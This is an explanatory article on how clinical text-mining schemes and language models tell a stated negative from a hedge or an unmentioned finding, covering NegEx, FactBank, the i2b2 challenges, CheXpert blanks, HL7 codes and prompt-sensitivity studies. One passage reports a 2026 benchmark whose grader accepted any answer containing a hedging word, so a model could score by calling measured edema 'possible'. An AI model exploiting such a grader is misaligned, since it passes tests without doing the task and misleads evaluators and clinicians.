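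The last row is for events that a source mentions without taking a position on whether they happened. Verbs such as "want", "hope" and "offer" introduce such events. For example, "He wants a flu vaccine" mentions the vaccination but doesn't indicate whether he got it. Of the labels for mentioned events, this one is the closest to "unknown", but it differs from "not mentioned" because the event does appear in the text.

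Each label also belongs to a particular source. *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines* (Saurí, 2008) uses the example of a news report in which Slobodan Milosevic's son said his father had been murdered. The son presents the murder as a fact, while the newspaper takes no position, so the same event gets two labels. Under the guidelines, annotators ignore their own beliefs about whether the son was right.

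A program cannot always get these labels from the nearest cue. Saurí and Pustejovsky compare three sentences about passengers carrying duty-free drinks onto planes. The carrying is a fact if countries "continue to allow" it, a negative if they "continue to refuse to allow" it, and uncertain if they "may refuse to allow" it. The verb directly governing "carry" is "allow" in all three, so the program has to work through the whole chain of verbs. Saurí and Pustejovsky's program did this with an F1 of 0.80 over all events, but only 0.70 when each type of label counted equally, which indicates that it did worse on the rarer labels.

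### Three sentences under three schemes

The tags below apply each scheme's published rules to invented sentences.

| Sentence | BioScope | CoNLL-2010 sentence task | FactBank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Pneumonia cannot be excluded." | hedge over the whole sentence | uncertain | possible, positive |
| "Swollen legs, probably from missed tablets." | hedge over "probably from missed tablets" | uncertain | swelling: certain, positive; missed tablets as the cause: probable, positive |
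| "His wife says he has pneumonia." | no tag | factual | wife: certain, positive; writer: underspecified |

All three schemes mark the doubt about pneumonia in the first sentence. They treat the swollen legs differently because the CoNLL task gives one label to the whole sentence. Anyone who used that label to decide which findings to trust would discard the swelling, even though the doctor saw it and doubted only its cause.

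The wife's statement has no hedge, so BioScope and CoNLL treat it as an ordinary assertion. Only FactBank records that the doctor did not vouch for it. Under FactBank's rules, "denies chest pain" gets two labels, because the patient is certain that he has no chest pain and the doctor who wrote it down is uncommitted. Clinical readers don't usually make this distinction. In the NegEx test, the physicians marked as absent all seven findings that the program had negated because of "denies". That shortcut is sensible for most purposes, but patients' denials are sometimes wrong, and a program that records the source lets a later reader see who said the finding was absent.

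### Four phrases that cause trouble

**"No evidence of pneumonia"** literally means that somebody looked for signs of pneumonia and found none, but doctors take it to mean that the patient doesn't have pneumonia. NegEx treated "no evidence of" as a negation cue 37 times in its test, and the physicians agreed that the finding was absent in 35 of them, slightly better than the result for plain "no". A program should therefore label the phrase a stated negative in a clinical note. It should also keep the name of the test if the note gives one, since a clear X-ray is weaker evidence against some diseases than against others.

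The test covered summaries from only two intensive care units. The convention of reading "no evidence of" as a negative also depends on somebody having looked, and a language model can easily break it. A model asked about hemoptysis might answer "there is no evidence of hemoptysis in the note", meaning that the note doesn't mention it. A doctor used to the clinical phrase could think that a colleague had asked the patient about it and got a "no".

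"Cannot rule out pneumonia" is a hedge, meaning that the writer has not found enough to confirm or dismiss the disease. NegEx lists "not rule out" as a false trigger, so it correctly avoids marking a negation, but it then applies its default label and loses the doubt. The similar phrase "pneumonia was ruled out" is a denial, while a doctor who enters "rule out pneumonia" as a diagnosis has not yet settled the question.

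**"Unlikely"** is a hedge that leans toward "no". NegEx counts it as a denial, and the physicians agreed both times it came up, but two cases are too few to be conclusive. Treating it as a denial can hide a real risk. In Bannelier and colleagues' data, about 3% of the patients whose doctors thought a lung clot unlikely turned out to have one. FactBank can record "unlikely" as probable and negative. The six labels of the 2010 competition have no equivalent, so a program using them must give "unlikely" the same label as either "possible pneumonia" or "no pneumonia".

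**"Not certain whether he has pneumonia"** expresses doubt without favoring either answer. "Not" negates "certain", so the phrase doesn't deny the pneumonia. In FactBank's terms, the writer is uncommitted. NegEx lists "not certain if" and "not certain whether" as false triggers, which again prevents a wrong negative but doesn't preserve the doubt.

### What programs get wrong

"Possible" was among the hardest labels in the 2010 competition. Clark and colleagues published how their program labeled all 883 "possible" mentions in the test.

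| Program's label | Mentions |
| --- | --- |
| Possible (correct) | 470 |
| Present | 383 |
| Absent | 19 |
| Hypothetical | 11 |

The program tagged 43% of "possible" cases as "present" and almost none as "absent". This is probably partly because "possible" made up fewer than 5% of the training examples and "present" made up two-thirds, so training favored "present" when a case was uncertain. Clark and colleagues also left out a competition rule that gave "possible" priority over "present" in ambiguous cases, and they thought adding it might remove many of these errors.

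Kim and colleagues raised the share of "possible" mentions that their program found from 45% to 54% by training a separate classifier for each label and adding new clues. One of these clues was a question mark next to the problem, because doctors often write "? pneumonia" when they suspect pneumonia.

Programs also mark stated facts as uncertain. Clark and colleagues' program read "question of pulmonary nodules in the chest" and applied the doubt to the liver metastases later in the list too, though the doctor had stated those as fact. Stinard's rule-based classifier makes this kind of error more often. In the sample Stinard checked, it found all 15 of the "possible" findings but gave the same label to 15 others. Of its 20 errors overall, 11 were findings that were definitely present but appeared near a word like "likely" or "concerning for". For example, it read "edema, likely due to noncompliance"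 as doubt about the edema (swelling), when the doctor was unsure only of the cause.

These two kinds of program make opposite errors. A program trained mostly on "present" examples labels a finding "possible" only when the evidence for that label is strong, while a rule triggered by any nearby hedge applies it on very little evidence. Which error is worse depends on the use. A suspected cancer recorded as confirmed can stay in a patient's record for years, and a real swelling marked as doubtful may go untreated.

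Stinard's 2026 benchmark also tested language models on 40 questions about uncertain findings. Its automatic scores for these questions are of little use because the grader accepted any answer that contained a hedging word and never compared it with the reference answer. A model could pass by writing that edema was "possible" when the doctor had measured it.

Stinard also graded the answers to 20 of these questions by hand. Claude Opus 4.6 got 25% right without any retrieved records and 75% right with the full system, whereas the automatic grader had scored it at 5% and 50%. Most of the improvement probably comes from having the patient's records at all, so the result does not measure how well the model interprets a hedge in them. Of the 40 answers, Stinard rated 3 potentially harmful and another 14 a minor safety concern, a worse record than in all but one of the benchmark's nine categories.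 A more direct test would ask a model for the status of one finding in a single sentence, and many of the test sentences would contain a hedge that applies to something else.

### The writer's doubt and the model's confidence

A model's confidence in a label is separate from the doctor's confidence in the diagnosis. "Possible pneumonia" is easy to label, so a good model should label it "possible" with nearly full confidence, even though the doctor was unsure whether the patient had pneumonia.

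A sentence can also be ambiguous without its writer being unsure. *The BioScope corpus* quotes the sentence "There is no primary impairment of glucocorticoid metabolism in the asthmatics." This may mean that these patients process steroid hormones normally, or that they do so poorly because of some other problem. The writer did not hedge and presumably knew which was true. A model has good reason to be unsure how to label the sentence, but it would be wrong to report that the writer was unsure.

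Even people are sometimes unsure about labels. On the radiology reports, BioScope's two annotators agreed on hedge cues with an F1 of 84%, compared with 91% on negation cues. A well-designed model should therefore be somewhat less confident when labeling hedges than when labeling denials. Its confidence in a label does not measure how likely the patient is to have pneumonia.

Kim and colleagues' program separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Each of its classifiers scores one label, and the program picks the label with the highest score. "Possible" can outscore the other labels by a wide or narrow margin, and the margin reflects only how well the text fits the label.

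The confidence scores in Stinard's classifier are harder to interpret. Each trigger phrase has a built-in score, from 0.85 to 0.98 for denials such as "denies" and from 0.35 to 0.75 for hedges such as "possible". The scores for denials must describe how likely the label is to be correct, since a patient who denies chest pain does not have a 90% chance of having it. The scores for hedges could mean the same thing, because half of the classifier's "possible" labels were wrong, but they could equally describe how likely the doctor thought the disease was. Someone who sees "pneumonia, possible, 0.5" cannot tell which is meant. Filtering out labels that score 0.8 or below would keep every denial but discard every hedge, including those the classifier labeled correctly.

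The same confusion can arise in a language model's prose. If a model writes "The patient may have pneumonia," the doubt could be the doctor's or the model's. Writing "the doctor wrote 'possible pneumonia'" makes it clear that the doubt is the doctor's. If the model is unsure whether it has understood the note, it can add that in a separate sentence.

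## From single mentions to a label for the whole record

A researcher picking patients for a pneumonia study wants one answer per patient, however often the records mention pneumonia. A program can combine the labels on single mentions, but it also needs a label for patients whose records never mention pneumonia. It can label a record "not mentioned" only after searching all of it.

The usual procedure has five steps.

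1. List the findings to ask about.
2. Search the whole record for mentions of each finding.
3. Label each mention, and drop any that concern somebody else, such as a parent.
4. If the remaining mentions of a finding have different labels, combine them with a fixed rule.
5. If no mentions remain, label the finding "not mentioned".

Step 5 is only as reliable as step 2. In *The Mayo/MITRE System for Discovery of Obesity and Its Comorbidities*, Savova, Clark and colleagues describe a program that followed roughly this procedure. One doctor had written "will hold off on statin since not hyperlipidemic", meaning the patient's blood fats were not high enough to need the drug. The program did not recognize the word "hyperlipidemic", found no other mention and labeled the condition "unmentioned" rather than absent. To find such errors, somebody has to reread a sample of the records labeled "not mentioned".

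### When mentions disagree

Suppose the man in the example note stays in the hospital overnight. By the next day, his record mentions pneumonia three times.

| Source | Words | Mention label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency note | "possible pneumonia" | possible |
| X-ray review that evening | "right lower lobe pneumonia" | present |
| CT scan next morning | "no pneumonia, old scarring at the right base" | absent |

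A doctor would conclude that he doesn't have pneumonia, because the CT scan came last and shows the lungs in more detail than an X-ray. Programs have used simpler rules. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), a paper on labeling chest X-ray reports, lets any "present" mention decide the label. If there is none, any "possible" mention decides, and then any "absent" one. *Clinical text classification with rule-based features and knowledge-guided convolutional neural networks* (Yao, Mao and Luo, 2019) describes Solt's program, which won a 2008 competition on obesity and ranked "absent" above "possible". Savova and colleagues' program took a vote, weighting each mention by its section of the record and the type of medical term. A tie went to "present" if it was among the tied labels, and otherwise to "absent".

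The table applies these rules to the man's record, with equal weights in the vote. The last column leaves out the evening X-ray review.

| Rule | All three mentions | Without the evening review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CheXpert | present | possible |
| Solt | present | absent |
| Mayo/MITRE vote | present | absent |

With all three mentions, every rule gives the wrong answer, because none depends on which mention came last. That matters more for a record that grows over several days than for a single X-ray report, which CheXpert's rule was written for. Without the evening review, the rules give different answers for a record that is easy for a person to read. Ranking "possible" above "absent" makes a suspected disease harder to overlook, but it also keeps the suspicion on the record after a test has ruled it out.

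### The 2008 obesity challenge

The competition that Solt won required teams to carry out the whole procedure. i2b2, the research center that later ran the 2010 competition on assertion labels, supplied 1,237 discharge summaries of patients who were overweight or diabetic. For each summary, a program had to label each of 16 diseases as present, absent, questionable or unmentioned. The diseases were obesity and 15 others that often accompany it, including asthma, gout and depression.

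An earlier i2b2 competition, in 2006, had a similar label for a single question, the patient's smoking status. The categories were current smoker, past smoker, smoker, non-smoker and "unknown". Annotators chose "unknown" when they could not determine the status, so a record that didn't mention smoking and one that was unclear about it could get the same label. The 2008 labels separated these cases.

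According to i2b2's instructions to the teams, two obesity specialists judged every summary in two ways. For the "textual" judgments, they relied strictly on what the summary stated, and a third doctor settled their disagreements. For the "intuitive" judgments, they inferred whether the patient had the disease. If a summary listed an asthma inhaler without naming asthma, the textual label would be "unmentioned" but the intuitive one might well be "present". The organizers removed "unmentioned" from the intuitive labels as irrelevant, since these judgments were about the patient, not the text.

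Yao and colleagues list the label counts for the training and test data, which add up as follows.

| Label | Textual | Intuitive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present | 5,400 (27.4%) | 5,552 (30.8%) |
| Absent | 152 (0.8%) | 12,462 (69.0%) |
| Questionable | 56 (0.3%) | 40 (0.2%) |
| Unmentioned | 14,066 (71.5%) | not an option |

The summaries contain only 152 explicit denials of a disease, so about 99% of the intuitive negatives concern diseases with no such denial. When the specialists had to judge a disease that the text did not mention, they nearly always answered "no".

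This was probably a good guess in most cases, because discharge summaries usually list a patient's long-term diseases. But nobody checked the answers against the patients, so the counts show how specialists interpret missing information, not how often they are right. The specialists also agreed less when they had to infer. Corrected for chance, their agreement was lower on the intuitive judgments for 13 of the 16 conditions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, it fell from 0.89 to 0.59 for acid reflux and from 0.79 to 0.44 for venous insufficiency (poor blood flow in the leg veins). i2b2 then released only the intuitive judgments on which both specialists agreed, which removed many of the hardest cases.

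### Why 65 stated negatives mattered so much

The textual test set had 8,044 labels, of which 65 were "absent" and 17 were "questionable". A program that never used either label could still get 99.0% of the answers right. i2b2 therefore ranked the teams by macro-averaged F1, which is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores. On this measure, the 17 questionable cases count as much as the 5,770 unmentioned ones, and that same program would score just under 0.50. i2b2 used the micro-average, which pools all the answers, as the secondary measure.

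| Program | Textual micro | Textual macro | Intuitive micro | Intuitive macro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solt (2008) | 0.976 | 0.800 | 0.959 | 0.675 |
| Mayo/MITRE (2008) | 0.967 | 0.738 | 0.941 | 0.620 |
| Yao and colleagues (2019) | 0.976 | 0.802 | 0.962 | 0.677 |

Solt's program came first on the intuitive task, second on the textual task and first overall among 30 teams. *Heart disease risk factors detection from electronic health records using advanced NLP* (Houssein, Mohamed and Ali, 2023) gives the competition's best score as 0.977, which looks like a micro-average. A reader who saw only this figure would think the problem was nearly solved.

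Savova and colleagues published scores for each label, from which we can work out the raw counts. Their best entry found 34 of the 65 stated negatives, with 12 false alarms. Another found 43, with 36 false alarms. Both had an F1 of about 0.98 for "unmentioned".

Programs had few denials to learn from. The training data contained 87 "absent" labels across 16 conditions, and none for depression. According to Yao and colleagues, the top four teams used only hand-written rules. *Recognizing obesity and comorbidities in sparse data*, Uzuner's 2009 overview of the competition, reports that the best textual programs removed unreliable parts of each summary, looked up disease names in the rest, detected negation and then applied rules. Eleven years after the competition, Yao and colleagues still used Solt's rules for "absent" and "questionable" in the textual task. They trained their neural network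 only to separate "present" from "unmentioned", which helps explain why the macro score barely moved.

Some of the reference labels were also doubtful. The specialists had marked obesity as absent in summaries that described patients as "severely malnourished" or "appearing very weak", and the Mayo/MITRE program lost points for answering "unmentioned". Savova and colleagues objected that such labels require inference and might belong with the intuitive judgments. That seems right, at least for "appearing very weak", which doesn't rule out obesity. Savova's team also found no text supporting the specialists' label in two other summaries. The test had only 65 negatives, so a few such cases noticeably change the score.

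Researchers still use these summaries, though not always in a way that tests denials. *Keyword-optimized template insertion for clinical note classification via prompt-based learning* selected three conditions, including depression, because each had only two labels. For depression, the two labels must be "present" and "unmentioned", since the training data had no others, so a high score on that task is no evidence that a program can recognize a stated negative.

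### CheXpert and its blanks

Irvin and colleagues wanted to train programs to read chest X-rays, which takes far more labeled images than radiologists have time to produce. They had 224,316 X-rays from Stanford Hospital and the radiologists' reports on them. Their program, the CheXpert labeler, turned each report into labels for 14 observations, such as pneumonia, fracture and fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion).

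The labeler works in three stages. It finds mentions by matching phrases from a list that radiologists compiled. It then classifies each mention with rules based on the sentence's grammar, checking for some hedges before it checks for negation. This order lets it read "cannot exclude pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) as doubt, where a rule triggered by "exclude" would have read it as a denial. Finally, it combines the mentions:

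- **positive** if at least one mention is positive
- **uncertain** if no mention is positive and at least one is uncertain
- **negative** if all the mentions are negative
- **blank** if there are no mentions

The one exception is "No Finding", a summary label for reports without any positive or uncertain disease.

Irvin and colleagues reproduce a sample report in which the labeler marked two observations positive, one uncertain and four negative, and left seven blank. The radiologist had written "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" but had not mentioned an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), so the labeler marked effusion negative and left cardiomegaly blank.

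On 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labeled, the program separated mentioned observations from blanks with a pooled F1 of 0.969, compared with 0.952 for negatives and 0.848 for uncertain labels. Its blanks were therefore mostly correct, but only about the text it searched, which was each report's "Impression" section, a short summary of the main points. If a radiologist described an enlarged heart in the "Findings" section but left it out of the Impression, the program would leave that observation blank. A later dataset labeled with the same rules, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019), also takes its labels from one section per report, which was the Impression in 83.2% of cases.

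Irvin and colleagues introduced blanks, but in the same paper they count each observation in the training data only as positive, uncertain or negative, and the three shares add up to 100%. The count for "No Finding" shows that they included blanks with the negatives. The labeler can mark "No Finding" only positive or blank, as Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) point out in *VisualCheXbert*, so the 171,014 negatives counted for it must all be blanks. Irvin and colleagues then test five ways of training on uncertain labels, such as ignoring them or treating them all as positive, but they run no such test for blanks.

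Some later projects merged the uncertain labels as well. *RadVLM* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. Its developers counted "uncertain" abnormalities as "absent" when they trained it to list the abnormalities on an image, so it learned to leave pneumonia off the list whether the radiologist wrote "possible pneumonia", wrote "no pneumonia" or didn't mention it. In Irvin and colleagues' counts, pneumonia was uncertain in 15,658 studies and positive in only 4,576, so this choice can mark pneumonia as absent in most of the reports where a radiologist raised the possibility.

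### What radiologists saw but did not report

Jain and colleagues tested how well report labels match the images. In 500 studies, five radiologists looked at the X-rays alone and voted on each condition, while another radiologist labeled the reports alone. With blanks counted as negative, the report labels were negative for 101 of the 151 studies in which the image readers found an enlarged heart, or about two-thirds.

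The researchers asked a radiologist to explain such disagreements. Intensive care patients have repeated X-rays, and their radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart unless something has changed. Some findings appeared only in the part of the report that the labeling radiologist had not been given. Other blanks arose because the labeling radiologist was instructed to mark only the most specific condition. A report of edema (fluid in the lungs) therefore got a blank for "lung opacity", and converting that blank to a negative contradicts the report, because edema is a kind of lung opacity.

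In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) also had radiologists reread CheXpert images to look for findings the reports had omitted.

| Finding | Share of real cases that the report omitted | Share of unreported cases that were real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pleural effusion | 16 of 142 (11.3%) | 16 of 81 (19.8%) |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 21 of 55 (38.2%) | 21 of 213 (9.9%) |
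| Cardiomegaly | 14 of 32 (43.8%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |

Reading each blank as "no" is right about 93% of the time for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), but it misses nearly half of the patients who have it. Both figures depend on the same 14 patients with the condition, a small number, so the exact rates could be well off.

Labels can also be wrong about what the report did contain. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2025 check in which two experts each disagreed with about half of 120 sampled CheXpert labels. In a parallel sample from MIMIC-CXR, the original report supported the expert in most disputed cases, often because the labeling program had misread a negation or its context.

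### Training on blanks as negatives

A model trained on these labels learns from radiologists' omissions as if they were observations. If radiologists often leave an enlarged heart out of intensive care reports, the training data includes many images of enlarged hearts labeled "no", and the model learns to leave them out too.

Karargyris, Wong and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting the Rule-Out Accuracy of Deep Disease Detection Using Class Weight Modifiers*, tried giving the blanks less influence. Their model had separate outputs for a finding and its denial, such as "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) and "no pneumothorax". A report that mentioned neither counted as zero for both, which taught the model that the patient had no pneumothorax and that "no pneumothorax" was false. Such reports made up 23% of the cases for pneumothorax, 50% for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) and 66%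 for pulmonary edema.

The researchers multiplied the penalty from these zeros by about 0.8 for the finding and about 0.2 for its denial. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the model ranks a random case with the label above a random case without it.

| Output | Equal treatment | Reduced weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumothorax | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| No pneumothorax | 0.69 | 0.80 |
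| Pulmonary edema | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| No pulmonary edema | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Consolidation | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| No consolidation | 0.82 | 0.83 |

A second network gave similar results. Most of the benefit came from no longer treating a missing mention as evidence against a denial. The test used only reports that explicitly affirmed or denied the finding, so it cannot show whether the model also did better on images whose reports did not mention it.

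Kobayashi and colleagues treat an unmentioned finding as having no label. Their method trains a model on pairs of draft reports that differ only in whether they mention a finding. The model should prefer the draft with the finding if the image shows it and the draft without it otherwise. The penalty for wrongly preferring a mention can't be calculated directly, because nobody knows which silent reports belong to patients without the finding. It can be estimated by subtraction. If α is the share of all images that show the finding, then

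(1 − α) × loss on true negatives = loss on all images − α × loss on true positives,

where each loss is the penalty for failing to prefer the draft that omits the finding. Reports that mention the finding supply the true positives, so the right-hand side needs no list of true negatives.

The subtraction works only if α is roughly right and radiologists omit findings at random. The second condition is doubtful, since the paper argues that radiologists tend to omit subtle findings. Kobayashi and colleagues relax this condition by dividing each disease into subtypes by severity and location and assuming random omission only within each subtype. They report detecting more findings across several diseases, including some that the original reports had left out.

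Blanks also affect programs that read checklists filled in by a model. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, trained a model to fill in a 12-item checklist from an X-ray, and a second model used the checklist to judge sentences from the report. Some checklists left out a finding that the report labels marked absent. Given such a checklist and a sentence like "no pleural effusion", one checking model accepted the sentence 1% of the time and another accepted it 97% of the time.

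Writing "absent" in the blanks made nearly all the checking models accept these sentences. It also made them accept around nine in ten or more of the negative sentences about findings that were left blank but labeled present. In the format used for training, which fills the blanks and puts the findings in a fixed order, the estimated gain from training rose from 3.8 to 6.0 percentage points with one checker and fell from 7.0 to 3.1 with another. Neither change was statistically clear by itself, but the difference between the two changes was, and most of that difference came from the added absences.

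### How data formats keep or lose the difference

A label survives only if the format used to store it can represent it. A yes/no field can't record "not mentioned". Similarly, an empty list of diagnoses or allergies could mean that the patient has none or that nobody asked.

*CLEAR* (2025) is a method for evaluating radiology reports. The radiologists who advised on it found that "unmentioned" overlapped heavily with "negative", because radiologists often don't write down normal findings. Its annotators therefore choose one of five labels for each condition and separately record whether the report mentions it. This is similar to having the intuitive and textual judgments of 2008 side by side, and it lets later users see which negatives came from the text.

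Hospitals need the distinction too. A doctor about to prescribe penicillin can rely more on "no known allergies" than on an empty allergy box. HL7, which publishes standards for exchanging health records, has separate codes for the two in its *International Patient Summary Implementation Guide*.

| Situation | Yes/no field that defaults to "no" | Plain list | HL7 code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The patient has no known allergies | no | empty | "no known allergies" |
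| No information is available | no | empty | "no information about allergies" |

FHIR, HL7's current standard for exchanging records, also lets a program attach a reason to an empty list, such as "not asked" or "nil known". HL7 defines "nil known" as a clinician's judgment after reasonable investigation and explicitly says it is not a default for a computer to fill in. *No Section Information Allergies*, an HL7 example for an older document format, includes a similar warning in a code comment that this is not how to record "No Known Allergies".

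Even a format with the right codes can be awkward to search. According to HL7's *FHIR 11101*, an issue tracker entry, an early version of FHIR offered three ways to record "no known allergies". FHIR's guidance advised against using an empty list with a reason, so that a program could find all the allergy information in one place. Otherwise, a program that looked only for allergy entries would miss the stated negative and treat the patient as if nobody had asked about allergies.

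For single fields, HL7's *DataAbsentReason* lists 15 codes for why a value is missing. These are the most relevant, with examples from the man's visit.

| Code | Example |
| --- | --- |
| asked-unknown | The doctor asked when the cough began, and he could not remember. |
| asked-declined | He refused to say whether he smokes. |
| not-asked | Nobody asked whether he had coughed up blood. |
| not-performed | The hospital did not do a blood test. |
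| masked | Privacy rules hide the result. |
| temp-unknown | The laboratory has not finished the test. |
| unknown | A value should exist, but nobody using the record knows it. |

A nurse filling in the form during the visit can choose between these codes, but a language model reading the note afterwards often can't. For hemoptysis, "not-asked" would be a guess, because the doctor may have asked without writing down the answer. None of the 15 codes means "this document does not mention it". The general code "unknown" is the closest, and a program that uses it should also store which documents the model searched.

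## Whether language models separate "no" from "not documented" when extracting data

Separate codes for "no" and "not documented" help only if whoever assigns them can tell which one applies. Researchers increasingly use language models for this task. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Martin Murin tested how consistently two OpenAI models choose between the codes.

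The models read discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from a Boston hospital, and filled in 17 flags for each summary. Some flags cover events during the stay, such as shock or a kidney injury. Others cover the patient's circumstances, such as living alone, or plans for discharge, such as home nursing. Each flag is "yes", "no" if the summary states a negative, or "not_documented" if it gives no information.

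Murin used the March 2026 versions of GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano, and wrote three prompts for the same form. Prompt A explains the task in prose, Prompt B has the model find relevant text in the note before it picks a value, and Prompt C is a questionnaire. All three include the rule that if the note doesn't mention something, the value is "not_documented", not "no".

### How to measure agreement

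Suppose prompts A and B each produce an answer about hemoptysis for 100 notes. These numbers are invented.

| | B: yes | B: no | B: not documented | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: yes | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| A: no | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| A: not documented | 1 | 6 | 73 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 80 | 100 |

The answers match for 9 + 4 + 73 = 86 notes. But both prompts produce "not documented" 80% of the time, so many answers would match even if they had nothing to do with each other. The agreement to expect by chance is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.66. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

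κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) = 0.59

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is chance level.

Merging "no" and "not documented" into a single label, "not yes", turns the 12 notes with "no" from one prompt and "not documented" from the other into matches. Observed agreement rises to 98%, chance agreement to 82% and kappa to 0.89. In this example, the two prompts nearly always agree on which notes report hemoptysis, and they disagree mostly on whether the other notes deny it.

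### What changed when the prompt or the model changed

Murin ran all three prompts on 6,500 notes with the small model and counted 24,523 disagreements.

| Type of disagreement | Share |
| --- | --- |
| "No" against "not_documented" | 68.6% |
| "Yes" against "not_documented" | 29.4% |
| "Yes" against "no" | 1.9% |

Merging "no" and "not_documented" in the same answers left 7,688 disagreements. As Murin acknowledges, merging any two labels can only lower the count, but merging "yes" with "no" would have removed just 1.9% of the disagreements. The small model rarely mistook a denial for a confirmation, and its answers mostly differed on whether there was a denial.

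The 6,500 notes have 110,500 flags in total, so the prompts disagreed on at most 22% of flags. But most flags are easy because most notes don't address them, so Murin relied on kappa. Both models processed a smaller set of 1,500 notes. The table shows the median kappa across the flags.

| Answers compared | Three labels | "No" and "not_documented" merged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small model, different prompts | 0.69 | 0.81 |
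| Large model, different prompts | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Small and large model, prompt A | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Small and large model, prompt B | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Small and large model, prompt C | 0.43 | 0.68 |

Replacing one model with the other changed the answers more than rewording the prompt did. A research team that switched models halfway through a study could therefore see its count of stated negatives jump, even if the doctors kept writing the same way.

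The field for the patient's mental status at discharge had a similar problem. Prompt C produced "intact" for a sizeable share of the notes that prompt B labeled "not_documented". If prompt B's labels were correct for those notes, prompt C reported a normal mental status where the notes contained no assessment.

### Revising the third prompt

Murin had tried to fix this problem before collecting these figures. In an early trial on 150 notes, prompt C often produced different answers from the other two. For example, it produced "no" for long-term cognitive impairment where they produced "not_documented".

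Murin built an automatic loop to find such clusters of disagreement. The loop had the larger model rewrite prompt C using a sample of the disagreements. It discarded any rewrite that added, removed, or renamed a field or allowed new values. It then ran the new prompt on the same notes and counted the disagreements again. After two rounds, the targeted disagreements had fallen from 547 to 75, a drop of 86%.

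The revised prompt warns against answering "no" to four of the flags merely because the hospital stay looks uncomplicated, the discharge is routine or the patient is thinking clearly. This suggests that the small model had been inferring "no" from notes about patients who were doing well. A doctor might make the same guess, but the task was to record what was written in the note.

The loop aimed for agreement with prompts A and B, so if those two shared a mistake, adding it to prompt C would have counted as progress. Many disagreements also remained after the revision, since all 24,523 cases came from the revised prompts.

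Some of the remaining disagreement may come from differences between the prompts' rules, since even a model that followed each prompt perfectly could give different answers on some notes. If a note mentions a "palliative approach" but no visit from the palliative care team, prompt B requires "no". Prompts A and C specify only that such a mention doesn't count as a consultation, so either "no" or "not_documented" could fit. For a patient with sudden confusion and no known dementia, prompts A and C require "no" for cognitive impairment, while prompt B allows either label. A note that describes only the confusion doesn't state that dementia is absent, so the "no" also conflicts with the prompts' general rule about silence.

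### Unstable answers and wrong answers

Nobody labeled the notes by hand for this study, so it measures how stable the answers are, not how accurate. If a flag has one right value, every disagreement includes at least one wrong answer, but the study cannot show which answers are wrong. It also cannot detect a mistake that all three prompts share. If every prompt produced "no" for a symptom that the note never mentioned, Murin would have counted three matching answers.

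Murin could compare the small model's answers on kidney injury with the hospital's billing codes. Depending on the prompt, the model found the condition in 14.4% to 16.6% of notes, and the codes listed it for 15.4% of patients. Agreement between the two, measured by kappa, was 0.77 to 0.78. This suggests that the model's "yes" answers were reasonably good for kidney injury. Billing codes list the conditions that patients have, so they don't provide a similar check on its "no" answers.

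Both models also ran without a reasoning mode, which lets a model work through a problem before it answers. Reasoning might help a model check whether a "no" is based on words in the note, but Murin did not test this.

### Whether the larger model does better

The paper gives conflicting accounts of how well the larger model separates "no" from "not_documented". One passage describes it as slightly less consistent at this than the small model. Another explains some of the results by saying that the larger model "rarely confuses" the two.

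The numbers fit the first account better. Merging the labels raised the larger model's kappa by 0.23, compared with 0.12 for the small model. If the larger model rarely confused the labels, merging them would have barely changed its kappa. The kidney injury flag shows the same pattern. With three labels, the larger model's kappa between prompts was about 0.40 lower than the small model's, but after merging it was 0.06 higher.

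The pattern does not hold for every flag. For cognitive impairment, the larger model's kappa was 0.42 higher with three labels but only 0.19 higher after merging, so the small model had more trouble with the distinction there. Kappa also depends on how often each label occurs, and Murin published the breakdown by type of disagreement only for the small model. Read cautiously, the results suggest that the larger model was more consistent about "yes" but not generally better at telling "no" from "not documented".

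### Why overall accuracy hides the confusion

To count errors, researchers need notes that people have labeled. In *Toward Automatic Filling of Case Report Forms*, Kaczmarek, Ferrazzi and colleagues (2026) had clinicians fill in a 134-item research form for each of 290 emergency notes from a hospital in Turin. "Unknown" was a valid answer for every item and the correct one for 96.4% of them.

The researchers then gave the task to Llama 3 8B, a small open model, which got 92.0% of the items right. A program that always answered "unknown" got 96.3% without extracting anything. The model had the higher macro-averaged F1, 0.548 compared with 0.353.

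Accuracy can hide mistakes about "no", as this invented example shows. A form has 1,000 fields, of which 900 are not documented, 70 are "yes" and 30 are "no". The second and third programs below make only the mistake described.

| Program | Accuracy | Accuracy with "no" and "not documented" merged | Stated negatives found | "No" answers that the notes support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers "not documented" | 90% | 93% | 0 of 30 | gives none |
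| Labels every denial "not documented" | 97% | 100% | 0 of 30 | gives none |
| Answers "no" for 30 silent fields | 97% | 100% | 30 of 30 | 30 of 60 |

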